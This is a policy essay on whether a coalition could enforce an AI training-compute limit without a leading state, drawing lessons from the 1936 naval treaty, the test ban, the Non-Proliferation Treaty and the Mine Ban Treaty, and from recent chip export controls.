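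Retaliation has already weakened the controls. In September 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. That November, after trade talks with China, it suspended the rule for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). A year later, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, The Korea Times reports. Coalition members would be similarly tempted to relax safety rules whenever they wanted something else from the state that had not joined.

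The more serious danger is war, especially over Taiwan. If China couldn't buy from TSMC, it would lose less if a war destroyed TSMC's factories, and it might want to deny them to its rivals. For now it would still lose a lot. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as America's, because its industries use so many ordinary chips. A coalition could preserve that reason for restraint by withholding only AI chips and the equipment to make them.

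A coalition that cuts off a state's supplies may provoke a war. The United States and its allies cut off most of Japan's oil in 1941, and Japan went to war within months, partly to seize new supplies. AI chips are less urgent than fuel, since an army can fight without new ones and the old ones keep working. They would become more urgent if governments came to believe that the next few months of AI development would decide who dominated the world.

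So far the controls haven't caused a break in relations. The November rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two governments kept discussing how to warn each other of AI accidents. Talks can evidently continue under partial, negotiable restrictions on chips. A complete cutoff of chips, memory and equipment would be far more hostile, and the past few years are a poor guide to how China would respond to one.

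## Past arms limits that a leading power refused to join

Governments have never tried a binding AI limit without a leading state, but they have signed several arms treaties that a major power refused to join. Four of them dealt with different dangers: a naval race, radioactive fallout, the spread of nuclear weapons, and landmines.

| Treaty | Major powers outside | What they did | Did the danger fall? |
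|---|---|---|---|
| Second London Naval Treaty, 1936 | Japan | Secretly built much larger battleships | No |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | France, China | Tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 | Yes, a great deal |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | France and China until 1992; India, Pakistan and Israel still | Kept or built nuclear weapons | Probably |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | United States, Russia, China | The US limited its own use; Russia mined Ukraine | Yes, then partly reversed |

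### The naval treaty that Japan refused

The 1936 treaty is the closest match to a partial AI agreement, because it limited how powerful a weapon could be and one of the three strongest naval powers did not join.

Since 1922, treaties had held the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese admirals resented the smaller share, and on 29 December 1934 Japan formally renounced the 1922 treaty, according to EBSCO. At a conference in London a year later, it demanded the same upper limit for all three navies. Its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936 when the others refused. This caused little alarm, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, because American and British leaders were confident of winning any arms race with Japan.

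The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without Japan that March. It limited individual ships but dropped the earlier treaties' caps on the total size of each fleet, so the members had already settled for less. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced on NavWeaps, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, aircraft carriers to 23,000 tons and submarines to 2,000 tons. Members had to share their building plans every year and give four months' notice before starting a ship. Their shipyards could not build oversized ships for anyone, so a non-member could not order one from them.

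The treaty also allowed for Japan's absence and let it join at any time. The 14-inch gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 treaty had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship that exceeded the size limits, a member that wanted to exceed them too had to tell the others what it planned and why, then consult them. After three months it could exceed the limits as far as its security required, unless the members had agreed otherwise.

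### How Japan reacted

In December 1936 Japan's navy minister said that publishing his building plans would weaken the country's defences and draw it into a naval competition, according to a telegram from the American ambassador, Joseph Grew (1936). Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo suspected another motive. They thought Japan might build a battleship of up to 50,000 tons to make existing ones obsolete, so that it could equal other navies in quality without equalling them in numbers.

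Japan rejected the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937. According to Hansard (1937), the record of parliamentary debates, a British member of parliament suggested that the treaty's value was now "practically nil", but Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, disagreed.

The gun limit then rose to 16 inches, which helped the Americans more than the British. Britain had needed to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan gave its answer, so it built all five ships of its new class with 14-inch guns. The United States still had time to switch to bigger ones. The historian Matthew Wright, who describes this for Navy General Board, adds that Britain had pushed for the lower limit, largely to save money.

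In November 1937 Japan secretly started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The other navies knew of it only through rumours. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances in February 1938, and it refused. In its reply to Washington, quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, Japan argued that sharing information would not contribute to fair disarmament without a limit on numbers.

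### How the members used the escape clause

The refusal left the members with a legal problem, since the clause on size applied only if an outsider had actually exceeded the limits. Cordell Hull (1938), the US secretary of state, admitted to his London embassy that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of this. He based the American case on Japan's silence instead. Britain similarly announced that because Japan would not deny the reports, it had to treat them as substantially correct (*Navy Strength*, a newspaper article of April 1938, Papers Past). The same article quotes Japanese naval circles as warning that larger American ships would compel Japan to build larger ones too, although Japan had by then been working on the *Yamato* for five months.

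The members still had to agree on a new limit. Hull at first wanted no limit, and American designers were sketching ships of about 49,000 tons. Britain wanted about 40,000, partly because its home dockyards could not take ships more than 110 feet wide. On 30 June they settled on 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told parliament that this was the lowest figure they could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same.

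Some states accepted the treaty's limits even as those limits loosened. Germany, which had a separate naval agreement with Britain, accepted the 45,000-ton limit on the same day. Italy had stayed out in 1936 but joined in December 1938, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Neither decision made Europe much safer. Britain suspended its obligations on 3 September 1939, the day it went to war with Germany.

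The treaty does not appear to have reduced any danger. Japan's new battleships were almost 20,000 tons heavier than even the revised limit, because Britain and the United States had badly underestimated them. The members had also spent three months negotiating over battleships, which were becoming less important, and Japan used aircraft carriers when it attacked the United States in 1941. A cap on training compute could fail in the same way if developers found another route to dangerous capabilities.

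The earlier treaties, which included Japan, did better. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians generally agree that the system as a whole cut military spending and improved relations for a time. That supports sceptics who think the absent state's membership is decisive. But the escape clause kept the remaining members under a common limit when each could have abandoned limits altogether.

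### An AI limit that loosens if an outsider goes further

A coalition could write a similar clause into an AI agreement. For example, the agreement could cap training runs at 10^25 operations but raise the cap to 3 × 10^25 if a developer in the absent state exceeded the lower figure. Members would lose less by joining, since an outsider could not get far ahead of them while they complied. A member worried about an outsider could also stay in the agreement under the higher cap, rather than leave as it would under Finke's proposed withdrawal clause.

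The coalition would need to decide what counts as evidence that an absent state has exceeded the cap. Japan could delay the others by refusing to answer, and an absent state could do the same by refusing to answer questions about its data centres. But if silence were enough to raise the cap, a secretive state that had stayed below 10^25 would cause the members to loosen their limits unnecessarily. As a compromise, the coalition could require both a refusal to answer and some outside evidence, such as satellite images of a very large data centre or a released model that probably took more compute than the cap allowed.

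It would also help to set the higher limit in advance. The 1936 treaty did this for guns but not for the size of ships, and the members then took three months to agree on a new size. That delay was tolerable when a battleship took about four years to build, but it would use up almost half of a seven-month lead in AI.

Members would also have to be ready to use the higher limit. Like Britain in 1937, a country that had built no data centres for larger training runs would be entitled to something it could not produce in time. The coalition could let members build these data centres and inspect the sites to make sure they ran nothing above the cap. This would speed up a response but also make it easier for a member to cheat or leave.

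A clause that lets members match an outsider's weapons suits some dangers much better than others. Matching Japan's bigger battleships made sense because a bigger battleship offered some protection against another. Matching the absent state's AI might likewise prevent it from dominating everyone else. But if the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, a coalition that builds one to match its rival creates a second source of catastrophe. Members worried about that would want a fixed limit that applied whatever outsiders did.

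The 1936 clauses could only loosen the limits, although the members planned talks for 1940 on making ships smaller. An AI coalition could promise to lower its cap if the absent state stayed below a stated level. That state would then have something to gain from restraint without signing anything.

### The test ban without France and China

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France, which had exploded its first bomb in 1960, and China, which exploded its first in 1964, refused to sign. Both saw the treaty as a way for the existing nuclear powers to keep their advantage.

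Before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect, its three original signatories had carried out more than 400 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, with a combined force of roughly 410 megatons. More than half of that force came from tests in 1961 and 1962. The three states stopped testing in the atmosphere when the treaty took effect. France and China, which stayed outside it, went on to carry out between 60 and 70 atmospheric explosions with a combined force of about 30 megatons, so they offset only a small part of the treaty's benefit.

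The average person's yearly radiation dose from weapons tests also fell. It peaked in 1963 at slightly more than 0.1 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and was around 0.005 millisieverts by 2000. Some of that decline came from the natural decay of older fallout, but the dose could not have fallen so far if the United States and the Soviet Union had kept testing at the pace of 1962.

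The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain might have stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, since they had already learned to test underground. But an earlier informal pause, which began in 1958, ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The treaty lasted, even though two new nuclear powers, France and China, ignored it.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout even though France and China refused to join, because every atmospheric test that members gave up meant less fallout. The treaty also required little of its members. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 1,000 further tests underground and kept improving their weapons, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race itself. Its nearest equivalent in AI would be a rule requiring developers to test dangerous systems in secure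 facilities, without limiting how capable those systems could become.

France and China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and New Zealand sent a frigate to protest near the French test site. France moved its tests underground after 1974, and the court held that its public promises to do so were legally binding. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980, and in 1986 it announced that it would conduct no more.

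Outside pressure probably helped persuade France to stop testing in the atmosphere, but France could also get the data it wanted from underground tests. France's last atmospheric test came eleven years after the treaty, and China's came seventeen years after. Such delays matter as much for AI, because a state that stayed out and took that long to follow a limit would probably have had time to build whatever the limit was meant to prevent.

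### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 without France and China. Members that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. All other members promise not to build any, and inspectors check that they comply. France and China would have been allowed to keep their weapons under the treaty, so their refusal mattered mostly because they could sell or give away nuclear technology.

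France and China both stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, but they behaved differently in the meantime. France announced in 1968 that it would act as if it had signed. In the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants that could have produced plutonium for bombs, but it dropped both sales under American pressure. China denounced the treaty and reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside. China announced its own decision to join two months later.

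This is an encouraging example of absent powers joining, but they did not have to give up any warheads. An AI coalition could similarly offer to let the absent state keep its existing systems. That would be easier for the state to accept than a halt, but it would also preserve the state's lead.

India, Pakistan and Israel would have had to disarm to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three still refuse. Finke notes that Israel probably had nuclear weapons before the treaty existed, while India and Pakistan first demonstrated theirs later. The treaty's members tried to make it harder for countries outside it to build weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main suppliers responded by coordinating their export rules. Those rules slowed India's nuclear industry but did not reverse its weapons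 programme.

In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade, although India had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor given up its nuclear weapons. The United States had urged the exemption because it wanted India as a partner. A coalition that penalised a leading state for staying out of an AI agreement could expect similar pressure to make an exception, since that state would be a much larger market than India was.

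A state outside a treaty can also undermine its members' restraint. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all treaty members during at least some of the dealings. A non-member with advanced AI could spread the technology far more easily by releasing an open-weight model.

Even so, nuclear weapons spread less than many people feared. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty and American alliances both helped, though nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Under the treaty, a government that gave up the bomb could have inspectors check that its neighbours had done the same. Japan and West Germany had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea to abandon its weapons programme.

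North Korea is the only state to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal before it took effect, and left in 2003. One departure among about 190 members in more than fifty years is a good record. But the treaty mainly keeps weaker states from catching up with the most powerful ones, so the most powerful states had strong reason to support it. An AI limit that a leading state refused to join would have to last without that state's support.

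### The Mine Ban Treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is a better test of whether states can establish a rule against the wishes of the strongest ones. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel landmines, and must destroy the ones they have. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The Clinton administration wanted an exception for the Korean Peninsula, where mines help defend South Korea, but the other negotiators refused.

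More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, but by the early 2020s about a dozen still made them or reserved the right to. Legal trade almost disappeared, and treaty members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Campaigners' annual counts of people killed or injured fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

Casualties then rose to about 9,000 in 2016 and were around 6,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. Much of the increase came from wars in Syria, Afghanistan, Yemen and Ukraine, and from home-made mines laid by armed groups that had signed no agreement. The counts include other explosives left behind by wars and miss many victims, so they are a rough guide to the treaty's effect, especially since the earlier fall was partly due to the end of several wars and to money for clearing minefields.

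### Does such a treaty change outsiders?

The political scientist Adam Bower thinks a treaty can change states' behaviour even when great powers refuse to join. His book *Norms Without the Great Powers* studies the mine ban and the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia and China refused to join. According to a review in E-International Relations, the book challenges scholars who assume that the success of global rules depends entirely on great powers. In an article on the mine ban, Bower argues that a treaty can put social pressure on both members and non-members. A state that uses a weapon most others have renounced has to justify itself to allies, voters and its own officials. He finds that the treaty changed behaviour even in major military powers such as the United States.

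The Mine Ban Treaty seems to have influenced what American presidents considered acceptable, but a new president or a war could quickly undo that influence. In 2014 Barack Obama stopped buying anti-personnel mines and banned their use outside Korea, which brought US policy close to the treaty. Donald Trump lifted those restrictions in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022. In November 2024 Biden nevertheless agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, which as a treaty member was not supposed to accept them.

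Some of the restraint also came before the treaty was signed in 1997. The United States last used these mines on a large scale in the Gulf War of 1991 and banned their export in 1992. The treaty could not have caused the export ban, though the campaign against landmines may have influenced it.

Bower acknowledges that critics have called treaties of this kind utopian and counter-productive because they lack the states with the most money and military power to make them work. The United States, Russia and China did all accept a weaker agreement, revised in 1996, that restricts how armies may use mines and requires the mines to be detectable. That agreement had done too little to satisfy the governments that went on to negotiate the ban, though a critic could say that diplomats should have concentrated on strengthening it. States could belong to both. An AI coalition could likewise agree on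 strict limits among its members while negotiating milder safety rules with the absent state.

Russia is the harder case for Bower's argument. It has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, despite 25 years of stigma against them. Social pressure works best on a government that cares what the treaty's members think of it, and has much less force on one already at war and under heavy sanctions.

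Russia's conduct also led five members to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not safely give up antipersonnel mines while Russia was using them. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed much less likely. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the Russian threat alone did not determine whether a country left.

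Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that withdraws during a war remains bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, and some other members objected that the treaty does not allow this. The rule was meant to hold states to their promise when they were most tempted to break it, but it led a country under attack to find another way out. An AI coalition would face the same difficulty if it banned withdrawal during a crisis, when members would be most afraid of the absent state.

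### How far the comparison with AI goes

Four treaties are too few to give a success rate, and they are unrepresentative because governments managed to sign all of them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the United States, Britain and Japan argued over cruisers at a 1927 conference in Geneva and reached no agreement. A search for partial treaties can easily miss failures like this because they produced no treaty.

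States also tend to join agreements that require little sacrifice. The nuclear powers that signed the test ban could continue testing underground, and most members of the mine ban had little need for mines. Their compliance may therefore reflect what they already wanted more than the force of a treaty. The countries that left the mine ban did so when it became a serious burden. A serious limit on frontier AI would be a burden from the start for any state able to build it.

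AI is also harder to observe than most of these weapons. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and a battleship sits in a dock for years while it is built, though Japan still hid the size of the *Yamato*. A large data centre is easy to see from above, but satellites can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Biological weapons are even harder to observe. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret programme under a treaty without inspections until defectors exposed it.

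AI probably differs most from these earlier cases in its commercial value. Nobody outside the arms trade loses much income when a country gives up landmines, and even the Montreal Protocol's members could switch to substitutes for CFCs. A state that stays out of an AI limit can sell better products as well as build better weapons. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and Wasil and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency encourages states to take part by helping them with those uses. But inspectors can usually distinguish a power station's fuel from bomb material, whereas the same AI model might be used both to write commercial software and to find ways to break into computer systems.

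AI also develops faster than nuclear weapons did. France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 22 years after it took effect, and the members were able to wait. Wasil and colleagues write that even slow-moving agreements have struggled with new technology, such as hypersonic missiles and synthetic biology. An AI limit could be out of date before governments ratify it.

AI limits have better prospects in one respect, because the leaders of a state that refuses to join might still slow AI development for their own country's safety. Japan's admirals had no similar reason for restraint, since they did not have to fear losing control of their own battleship.
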